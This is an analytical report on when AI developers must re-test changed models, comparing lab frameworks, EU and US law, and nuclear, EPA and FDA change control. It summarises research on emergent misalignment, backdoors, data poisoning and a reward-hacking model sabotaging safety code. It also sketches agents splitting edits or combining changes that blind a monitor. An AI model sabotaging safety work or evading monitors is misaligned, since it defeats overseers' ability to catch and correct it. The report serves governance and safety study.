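The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that employers use to select job applicants. A change is substantial if it comes after the system is on the market or in use, wasn't planned for in the provider's original assessment, and either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition depends on the change's effects, as in the nuclear rule, and sets no minimum size for the change.

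The most quoted number from EU law comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The modifying company's duties cover only what it changed. This rule determines which company is responsible, and it doesn't apply to a developer that modifies its own model. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does after the main pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

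The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to a rule on re-evaluation. This voluntary code gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests during development, which they can base on time, compute, stage of training or access to tools. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. Examples include a change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how people use it. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

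California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

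| Rule | Who measures | What follows | Changes before release or for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic | Full capability tests, then stronger safeguards if needed | They count |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic | A published analysis of the risks | They count if Anthropic judges an internal model significantly riskier |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | Capability tests, and safeguards above a threshold | Significant internal agents count if they substantially extend capability |
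| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A risk assessment | Large-scale internal use counts at the automated-research levels |
| EU substantial modification | The system's provider | A new conformity assessment | They don't count |
| EU one-third guideline | The company that modifies the model | Legal duties for the modified part | They count towards the total, but duties start when the model goes on the EU market |
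| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Lighter tests during development; a new assessment and report for models on the market | They count for the lighter tests |
| California and New York | The developer | A public report | No public report, but large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use |

In every row, the company that made the change also measures it. Most rows also depend on a word such as "significant", "material" or "substantial", which the same company interprets.

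### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a single number that all developers could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. After pretraining, the developer shows the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens:

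log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Lower values of this quantity, also called pretraining loss, are better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures from Pachocki's essay, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token has risen from about 37% to 47%.

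A trigger based on log-perplexity has a clear advantage over a calendar because it makes tests more frequent when models improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results from testing 13 models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A developer that tested its models after every fall of 0.02 would test about every 11 months at the old rate and about every seven weeks at the new one.

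Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He doesn't name the first limit or a start date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In a commentary on that piece, Downes (2026) called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Anthropic's chief executive has separately suggested legal speed limits on self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

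Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers can game it.

OpenAI's own models support the objection about missing capabilities. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127. A perplexity trigger would not have fired despite that gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also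 reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Kaplan worries that a cap on loss would push developers to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Comparing loss per token across companies is also difficult, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on a test text, and OpenAI uses its own private code.

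Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how a perplexity limit could be gamed with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

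Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. He and Kaplan differ mainly over whether the number is good enough to base a limit on. It is more clearly inadequate for change control, because many of the changes that matter happen after pretraining. At the example laboratory, 85 of the 200 changes that go to full evaluation each month are to the harness or the graders, and none of those 85 can affect the loss.

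### When a small change has a large effect

Triggers based on the size of a change make sense only if small changes usually have small effects. This is often roughly true for capability, but experiments since 2025 have found striking exceptions for behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

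In the comparison most useful for change control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a security class. The model trained on this data showed no broad misalignment. The two datasets had the same number of examples and nearly the same code, so no trigger based on the size of the change could have distinguished them.

They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent.

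In June 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a much smaller model, with only half a billion weights, by training it on bad medical advice. In a larger model, they produced it by training a single small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect without any deliberately harmful examples. They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

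These results have limits. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect with 500 examples than with 6,000, and weaker effects in some other models. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. In MacDiarmid's experiments, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model cheated just as much. This is reassuring for developers who know about the problem, but they still can't assume that a small change will have a small effect, since a short instruction made most of the difference.

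*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a study of small models that Clarke and colleagues published in November 2026, reports that poisoned examples with little effect alone created a hidden backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting ones. Presumably, the clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave. The finding may not carry over to large models, but if it does, a rule that exempts datasets with only a small share of suspect examples could exempt the more dangerous mixture.

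A defender of triggers can reply that they only schedule tests and were never meant to measure risk. This is a fair answer for Anthropic's old triggers, which scheduled tests of whether a model had become able to, say, help someone make a weapon. Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't teach a model biology, so it doesn't need to set off a compute trigger, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a test if something looked wrong.

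The answer is weaker when the model helps to train its successor. The model's behaviour then matters as well as its capabilities, and how long a bad change in behaviour goes unnoticed depends on the test schedule. If the example laboratory's agents began to behave badly just after a test, they would propose 12,000 changes before the next test six months later.

### One fine-tuning run under every trigger

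Suppose the example laboratory's agents run on a model with a trillion weights, which the laboratory trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. An agent proposes to fine-tune the model on 6,000 examples of fast code that the agent wrote. At 500 tokens each, the examples total 3 million tokens, and training on them would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the original training.

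Some of the fine-tuning examples have security holes that the agent didn't notice. The fine-tuned model is no better at programming, but it now gives misaligned answers to about 6% of general questions, as Betley's model did. The laboratory last tested the model fully three weeks ago, and only the laboratory's own agents use it.

| Trigger | Does it fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in effective compute | No | The model performs no better |
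| Six months of fine-tuning | No | Only three weeks have passed |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models | Not yet | Nobody has determined that the risk is greater |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold | No | The pace of progress hasn't changed |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | No | There is no significant gain in capability |
| EU substantial modification | No | The model isn't a high-risk system on the market |
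| EU one-third guideline | No | The laboratory is modifying its own model, and uses far less than a third |
| EU Code of Practice, updated report | No | The changed behaviour would count, but only if the model were on the market |
| California's public report | No | Nobody outside the laboratory gets the model |
| California's summary of internal risks | Yes, when the next one is due | The laboratory can report only risks that it has assessed |
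| A limit on perplexity | No | Developers measure it before fine-tuning |

The only trigger that fires does so because of the date, and it doesn't require a new test.

The laboratory's screening would do better, because the examples don't come from an approved source and so the change goes to full evaluation however small it is. The evaluator can then fine-tune a copy of the model and ask it 50 general questions. At a 6% rate of misaligned answers, the chance of getting at least one is about 95%. Asking the questions takes minutes, so the laboratory could do it after every fine-tuning run without waiting for a trigger.

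Fifty questions would probably miss a backdoor, since the model would behave normally unless one of them contained the trigger phrase. The evaluator would also have to check the training data, but reading all 6,000 examples in eight hours would leave about five seconds for each, so the evaluator reads a sample. If 10% of the examples are bad and the evaluator can recognise them, a sample of 30 will include at least one bad example about 96% of the time. If only 1% are bad, the chance falls to about 26%.

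## Counting small changes together

Anthropic's old fourfold trigger measured growth in effective compute from the last fully tested model, so ten small gains could set it off just as one large gain could. Under Section 50.59, by contrast, an operator compares each change with the plant as it stands after all earlier changes, so a hundred changes can pass one by one and leave a plant very different from the one the NRC approved.

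### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline stays at the last fully reviewed version of a system, while a rolling baseline moves forward with every accepted change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deliberately chose a rolling baseline. It explained in a 1999 notice that operators should judge a change using the most complete and accurate information, including the effects of changes made since the last update of the safety analysis report. For example, if an operator replaced a pump in 2003 and wanted to alter its power supply in 2010, an evaluation based on the old pump could easily be wrong.

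The trouble is that small increases add up. Under the 10% rule for radiation doses, each change may use a tenth of the margin that is left. If the margin starts at *M* and every change uses its full allowance, the margin after *n* changes is:

*M* × 0.9ⁿ

The table applies this to a control-room dose of 1 rem with a limit of 5 rem, and to the example laboratory's refusal test, where the model carries out 4% of harmful requests and the limit is 10%.

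| Full-size changes | Margin left | Control-room dose (rem) | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 59% | 2.6 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 3.6 | 7.9% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.6 | 9.4% |

After 22 changes, 90% of the margin is gone, even though every change obeyed the rule and neither quantity reached its limit. With a fixed baseline, the laboratory could add only 0.6 percentage points across all changes before someone had to review the result.

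A limit caps this kind of drift. Without one, as with most accident frequencies, small relative increases can keep compounding. If each change is allowed to raise a risk by 1%, the risk can double after 70 changes, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. The nuclear industry's draft guidance allowed a change to make an accident 10% more frequent, so eight changes could double the accident's frequency.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents that modify themselves, illustrates how small changes compound. If each generation is 1% less likely than the last to comply with safety rules, compliance falls by about 40% over 50 generations. This is a hypothetical example, not a measurement. The survey also cites work in which the decline looked manageable until it reached a threshold and alignment collapsed. If that happens, a formula that assumes steady decline will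 overestimate compliance in later generations.

These sums describe a worst case, since real changes rarely use their full allowance and some reduce risk. For AI, though, the changes that reduce risk may not roughly cancel out those that increase it. According to the survey, safety training can reduce a model's performance at reasoning, so a process that keeps whichever changes score best will tend to remove that training unless the score includes safety.

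In a 1998 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned about the cumulative effect of minimal increases in the probability and consequences of accidents. The proposal would have required operators to report how their changes affected both, so that NRC staff could track the totals. Many commenters called this burdensome and pointed out that they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only in words. The NRC agreed and dropped the proposed requirement in 1999. Operators must still keep the safety analysis report up to date, so it describes the plant's current state, but the rule doesn't require them to add up the effects of their changes.

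### Harm among the screened-out changes

Nobody measures the safety effect of the 1,800 changes that the example laboratory screens out each month. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance that a month contains at least one harmful change is:

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

The expected number of harmful changes that screeners miss is 1.8 a month, which fits the two that the laboratory's screeners missed earlier. So even if screeners are right about 99.9% of the changes they let through, at least one harmful change gets past them in five months out of six.

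The 83% assumes that the changes are independent, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the chance of a fault in another. This is doubtful when copies of one model write most of the changes. Suppose that in nine months out of ten, each change has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and in the other month the agents share a flaw that raises the chance to 0.91%. The average chance is still 0.1%, and the laboratory should still expect an average of 1.8 harmful changes a month. But only about 25% of months would contain any harmful changes, and a month with the flaw would contain about 16 on average.

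Because the changes are not independent, several consecutive months with no harmful changes on record are weaker evidence of safety than they would otherwise be. But one harmful change strongly suggests that there are more, so the laboratory should review everything the same agents proposed around that time.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One change might move the agents' logs to a new folder, and another might make the monitor treat an empty folder as a sign that no agent is running. If the monitor still reads the old folder, it will raise no alarm whatever the agents do. The 1,800 changes form about 1.6 million pairs, so if one pair in a million interacts badly, the laboratory gets one or two such pairs a month, which screening each change more carefully won't find.

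### Bundling and splitting

Whoever proposes a change decides what it includes, and this can determine whether it passes. One trick is to bundle a harmful change with a helpful one. Suppose half of the laboratory's 1,000 test requests ask for help with hacking and half for help with fraud, and the model carries out 20 of each, or 4% overall. One proposal adds examples of refusing to hack, which cuts the number of hacking requests the model carries out to 10. Another removes examples of refusing to help with fraud, which raises the number of fraud requests carried out to 34.

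The second proposal alone would raise the overall rate to 5.4%, an increase far above the 0.6 points allowed. Bundled together, the two proposals raise it to only 4.4% and pass. But after both changes, the model carries out 6.8% of requests for help with fraud, up from 4%.

In 1998 the NRC said that operators could treat two changes as one if the first caused the second. Installing a larger pump that needs a larger motor would be an example. But the NRC said operators could not combine changes so that one offset another that needed approval. Commenters wanted more freedom and proposed evaluating changes together if the changes addressed the same problem or belonged to a single planned project. In the final notice, the NRC agreed with many of these ideas and left the details to later guidance. It was less worried about offsetting by then because it had set out how to evaluate changes to equipment,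 inputs and methods of calculation.

Since 2020, the EPA has let a plant's owner count a project's reductions in emissions as well as its increases when working out whether the project needs a permit. Offsetting makes some sense for a single pollutant, since a ton of sulphur dioxide removed from one chimney makes up for a ton added at another nearby. But if a new version of a model refuses hackers more often, that doesn't make up for it helping fraudsters more often. A developer that allows offsets should therefore allow them only within one kind of harm.

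The opposite trick is to split a large change into small ones. Under the air-pollution rules, a change at a large plant may need a permit if it raises sulphur dioxide emissions by 40 tons a year. An owner with a 60-ton project could describe it as two projects of 30 tons each. In a 1993 memo about a 3M research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota, the EPA listed signs of such splitting, including several applications within a short time, how the company had funded the work and what its representatives had said about their plans.

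In January 2009 the EPA adopted a more general test. An owner had to combine projects that were "substantially related", meaning that they depended on each other technically or economically, or that one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Projects did not meet this test just because they happened at about the same time or served the plant's general purpose. The EPA would presume that projects more than three years apart were separate unless evidence showed otherwise.

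An environmental group then asked the EPA to reconsider the test, and the new administration suspended it within weeks. In 2010 the agency proposed to revoke the test but never finished doing so. The suspension lasted almost ten years, until the EPA, under another administration, decided in November 2018 to keep the 2009 test. States that ran their own permit programmes did not have to adopt it. Although regulators readily agreed that owners shouldn't split projects, they struggled to agree on what counted as a single project.

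An AI developer has better records than the EPA did, since it can see which agent proposed each change, for which task and to which files. But its agents can also split a large change into small ones much faster than the companies the EPA regulated could. Suppose an agent makes seven edits to a data filter, and each removes 5% of the remaining examples of refusing harmful requests. Together they remove 30%, as much as the filter that the laboratory's evaluators sent to prior review. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the agent will tend to make small edits if they are approved more easily and it learns from what is approved.

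### Heart devices approved as supplements

Nobody outside the company reviewed the changes in the histories above. Small changes can also add up when a regulator reviews each one, as heart device approvals in the United States show. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical evidence before it approves a new high-risk device, such as a pacemaker. To change the device later, the maker files a supplement to the original approval, and most kinds of supplement need no new clinical trial.

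*FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted the approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants from 1979 to 2012. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. Makers kept adding to an original approval for a median of 15 years. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design. The paper also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category that often covers significant design changes, and found that only 15 included new clinical data.

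Two of the devices approved in this way were Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, both leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. They entered the market as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s. Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data* reports that neither had been tested in humans. Doctors implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients before high failure rates led to recalls in 2007 and 2011. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the failures were linked to multiple deaths and that each lead's original approval had at least 80 supplements by 2012.

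These cases show that a long chain of approvals can lead to a device with little clinical evidence of its own. Reviewers of a new lead could rely on its resemblance to an older one, which might itself have been approved as a supplement. The cases don't prove that many small changes caused the failures, since a single bad design could have been enough.

Dubin and colleagues studied 373 high-risk devices of all kinds that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. The study can't show that the changes caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more, which would lead to both more changes and more reports of problems. A maker may also file supplements to fix a device that was already faulty.

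The connection is closer for the HeartMate II, a pump that helps a failing heart. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to one of its parts, the bend relief, and in 2012 there was a serious recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. The FDA's recall database doesn't list the earlier change, so a researcher had to look it up separately. An AI developer that wants to learn from its failures should record which changes each failure traces back to.

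### An agent that edits its own instructions

The most direct AI evidence comes from agents that write rules for themselves. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated apps, command-line jobs, and customer service for an airline and a shop. It compared 16 pairs of runs with and without self-editing, using two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. When an agent's scores stalled or fell, the agent could write itself a rule, such as to check a file's location before deleting it. A separate program, which the agent couldn't edit, decided whether to keep the rule.

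Where possible, the program replayed old sessions with the new rule. It used up to three sessions in which the agent had failed in the same way and up to two "protected" cases, in which something had worked. Scores ran from 0 to 1. To be kept, a rule had to raise its target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, without lowering any score by 0.05 or more in any session.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program kept 1,244. It rejected 383 based on replays. Of those, 211 (55%) fixed the problem that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. The other 172 didn't fix their problem.

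The 55% is a share of the rejected rules, so it doesn't measure how often a successful fix does damage. The program also kept 420 rules after replays, all of which had fixed their problem. Of the 631 successful fixes in total, 211, or one in three, did damage that the program detected. A developer that kept every edit that solved its problem would have kept those 211 too.

The true proportion could be higher, because the program replayed at most two protected cases and didn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. If an edit damages one in ten of the things an agent does well, two cases picked at random will miss the damage 81% of the time. The proportion could also be lower, because an agent's performance varies from run to run and some of the drops may have been chance. The researchers didn't repeat the replays to find out.

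For the command-line jobs, the program couldn't replay old sessions without rebuilding the whole environment. Instead, it monitored the next three sessions to see whether the failure came back, and it checked no protected cases. It rejected no rules in those four runs.

The study also found a case where rules that had passed individually seemed to do harm together. In the first quarter of the app tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 higher than an unmodified copy of itself. By the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

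The researchers had a second check for this kind of problem, which replayed all saved cases with all current rules in force. It missed the decline, and Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons it was bound to. The saved cases came only from sessions with a diagnosed failure, while the decline was spread over all the tasks. The check flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and the average decline was 0.033. And a replay might not reproduce how the agent looked up its rules in live use. All three problems could also affect an AI developer's regular re-tests.

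This was the only clear decline among the runs, but the researchers had results broken down over time for only five of them. On the same app tasks, the other OpenAI model kept its advantage as its rules grew from 10 to 47. Across all 16 pairs, the self-editing agents had higher average scores than the unmodified ones, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance.

The process raised costs by 72%, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long. The researchers didn't test agents that kept every rule without a check, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the checking. The scores measured task success but not safety, and the researchers assumed that the agents weren't trying to get around the checks.

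### Safety drift in other self-editing agents

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured safety directly in agents that stored their experience of household and web tasks and used it in later ones. Every 20 steps in the household tasks, the researchers recorded how often attacks on the agents succeeded. The rate rose sharply at the start and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

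This pattern differs from the steady 1% losses in the survey's arithmetic, and it makes the choice of baseline more important. A developer that first tested its agents after the early rise would treat the higher rate as normal. It would then see little change in later comparisons and might conclude that the agents were stable.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) collects similar results. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, went from completing 39.5% of unsafe requests to completing 55.3% as it modified itself. In another study, attacks on agents were more likely to succeed after the agents had learned only from harmless tasks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) summarises work by Shao and colleagues, who found that changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow can make it less safe. For instance, a model that trains itself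 may refuse fewer harmful requests.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that existing studies don't establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. To find out, researchers would need a normal stream of proposed changes, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of both rejected and accepted changes. The example laboratory already has the stream of changes. Its records of rejected changes would also help it tell whether its way of choosing changes causes the drift or the agents propose bad changes to begin with.

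The same survey cites a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't evolve continuously, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. The survey treats this as a design constraint, not a law about every real system. In practice, it means someone outside the loop has to keep checking that the agent is still safe.

### What each remedy costs and what gets past it

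A developer can respond to the accumulation of small changes in four main ways. The first is to compare each new version with a fixed baseline, which catches slow drift that comparison with the previous version can miss. Suppose the rate at which the laboratory's model carries out harmful requests starts at 4% and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month. If the laboratory applies the 10% rule by comparing each month's version with the previous month's, the drift passes for 11 months and the rate reaches 7.3%. If it compares each version with the original, the drift exceeds the 0.6-point allowance in the third month.

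To do this, the laboratory has to keep the old version in working order, including its grader and safety tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out, however, that a biased evaluator can distort which changes are chosen even if the evaluator never changes. A frozen grader that misses some kind of cheating will keep missing it, and the agents' changes may come to favour that kind of cheating.

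Another remedy is a total risk budget, which limits the sum of all the increases. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) describes one for nuclear operators that ask the NRC for an exemption or a licence amendment. An issue has a minimal impact only if it adds less than one in 10 million to the yearly chance of reactor core damage. The plant's total must also stay below one in 10,000 a year after the change. A plant at half that limit would have room for 500 changes of the largest permitted size. Only operators with a detailed risk model that the NRC has accepted can use this method. Zoulis and Kichline acknowledge that the combined effects of changes are sometimes difficult to model.

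The laboratory has no such model, so it would have to estimate each change's effect from tests. With 1,000 attempts per version, the typical error in the difference between two rates near 4% is about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than a whole budget of 0.6. If the laboratory counted every apparent increase against the budget and ignored apparent decreases, a harmless change would use about 0.35 points on average. Two such changes would use up the whole budget almost half the time. The 1,800 screened-out changes would not count against the budget at all, because nobody has measured them.

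Aggregation rules, such as the EPA's, take less work than periodic full re-testing because a program can group related changes, but they miss harm from changes that have no obvious connection. Full re-testing can catch that harm because it measures the combined effect of all the changes, whatever its source. It can also detect harm that is too small to notice in a single change. Suppose 30 changes each raise the rate of carrying out harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, from 4% to 7% in total. The laboratory would need about 610,000 attempts on each version to detect one of these changes reliably, but 1,000 attempts on each version would detect the combined increase about five times in six.

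| Remedy | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Keeping the old version, grader and tests in working order | Harm that the old tests don't measure |
| Total risk budget | A reliable estimate of each change's effect | Changes without an estimate, and interactions between changes |
| Aggregation rules | Deciding which changes belong together | Harm from changes that seem unrelated |
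| Periodic full re-testing | Computing, reviewers' time and delay | Harm done between tests, and behaviour that the tests don't cover |

The laboratory leaves out the risk budget and combines the other three. Its evaluators still use the current version to work out what a change would do, for the same reason the NRC does. A program groups changes that come from the same task, or that affect the same item in the baseline within 90 days, and counts each group as one change. The seven filter edits would therefore go to full evaluation together.

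Once a month, the laboratory also trains a small trial model with all the current changes and another with the last fully reviewed version of the training process. It runs the 18,000-attempt test on both. This takes 80 hours of the reviewers' time, as much as ten evaluations, so the laboratory hires another reviewer half-time.

If the new trial model does worse, the laboratory has to find out why. If one change is responsible, the laboratory can find it by undoing half of the month's changes, training again to see whether the problem goes away, and repeating this with whichever half contains the fault. Eleven rounds are enough to find one change among 2,000. This search doesn't work when 30 changes each did a little harm, because each half makes the model somewhat worse. The laboratory then has to either undo all of the month's changes or send them to prior review together.

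If the reviewers accept the new version, it becomes the next fixed baseline. If they do this every quarter and the rate rises by the full 10% of the remaining margin each time, the baseline is rolling again, only more slowly, and 90% of the original margin would be gone after 22 quarters, or five and a half years. The laboratory therefore keeps its first set of scores permanently and shows reviewers the total change since then each time they decide whether to move the baseline.

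## Approving a class of changes in advance

Reviewers can also approve changes before anyone has proposed them. They examine a plan that lists the changes a developer may make, the tests each change must pass and what happens if a change fails. The developer can then make any change on the list without a new review.

Approving a class of changes in advance suits products that need the same kind of change many times. A company that sells a program for reading X-rays may want to retrain it whenever enough new images are available. Without advance approval, each new version could need its own application to the regulator, even if only the data had changed.

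### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA proposed plans of this kind for AI-enabled medical devices in 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker of an approved device doesn't need a further application for a change that follows its plan, if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published guidance in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

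The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and states how often the maker expects to make them and whether software will apply them automatically. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it against pass marks set beforehand, and update devices. The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

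One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. A new version passes if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the share the original device detected. The agency recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version, which combines a fixed baseline with a rolling one.

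If a version fails the test, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the agency can seize the device.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, made under a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked dataset from patients whose records they hadn't used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

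A plan can't cover a change in what a device is for. In the monitor example, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new application to claim that ability, because the plan contained no tests for it. Similarly, the plan for a program that analyses photographs of skin lets the maker add phones whose cameras meet a set specification, but not heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use themselves. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA review too.

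The agency will consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for such updates. Experience with this is limited so far. *AEGIS*, an article on monitoring medical AI, reports that makers generally lock their devices once they are on the market.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called makers' low use of the plans a missed opportunity but couldn't explain it.

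Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more among radiology devices cleared in 2025, for a total of at least 50. Poor records may explain some of the disagreement, since the FDA's database and the devices' public summaries conflicted for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans. The summaries also didn't mention continuous performance monitoring or triggers for retraining, so outsiders can't tell whether makers would notice a device getting worse.

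### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a much shorter version of the same idea to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. If the provider set out a change in its first conformity assessment and in its technical documentation, the change isn't a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might list five exact changes with a test for each, or write that the system "will adapt to new data". For many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve the description beforehand.

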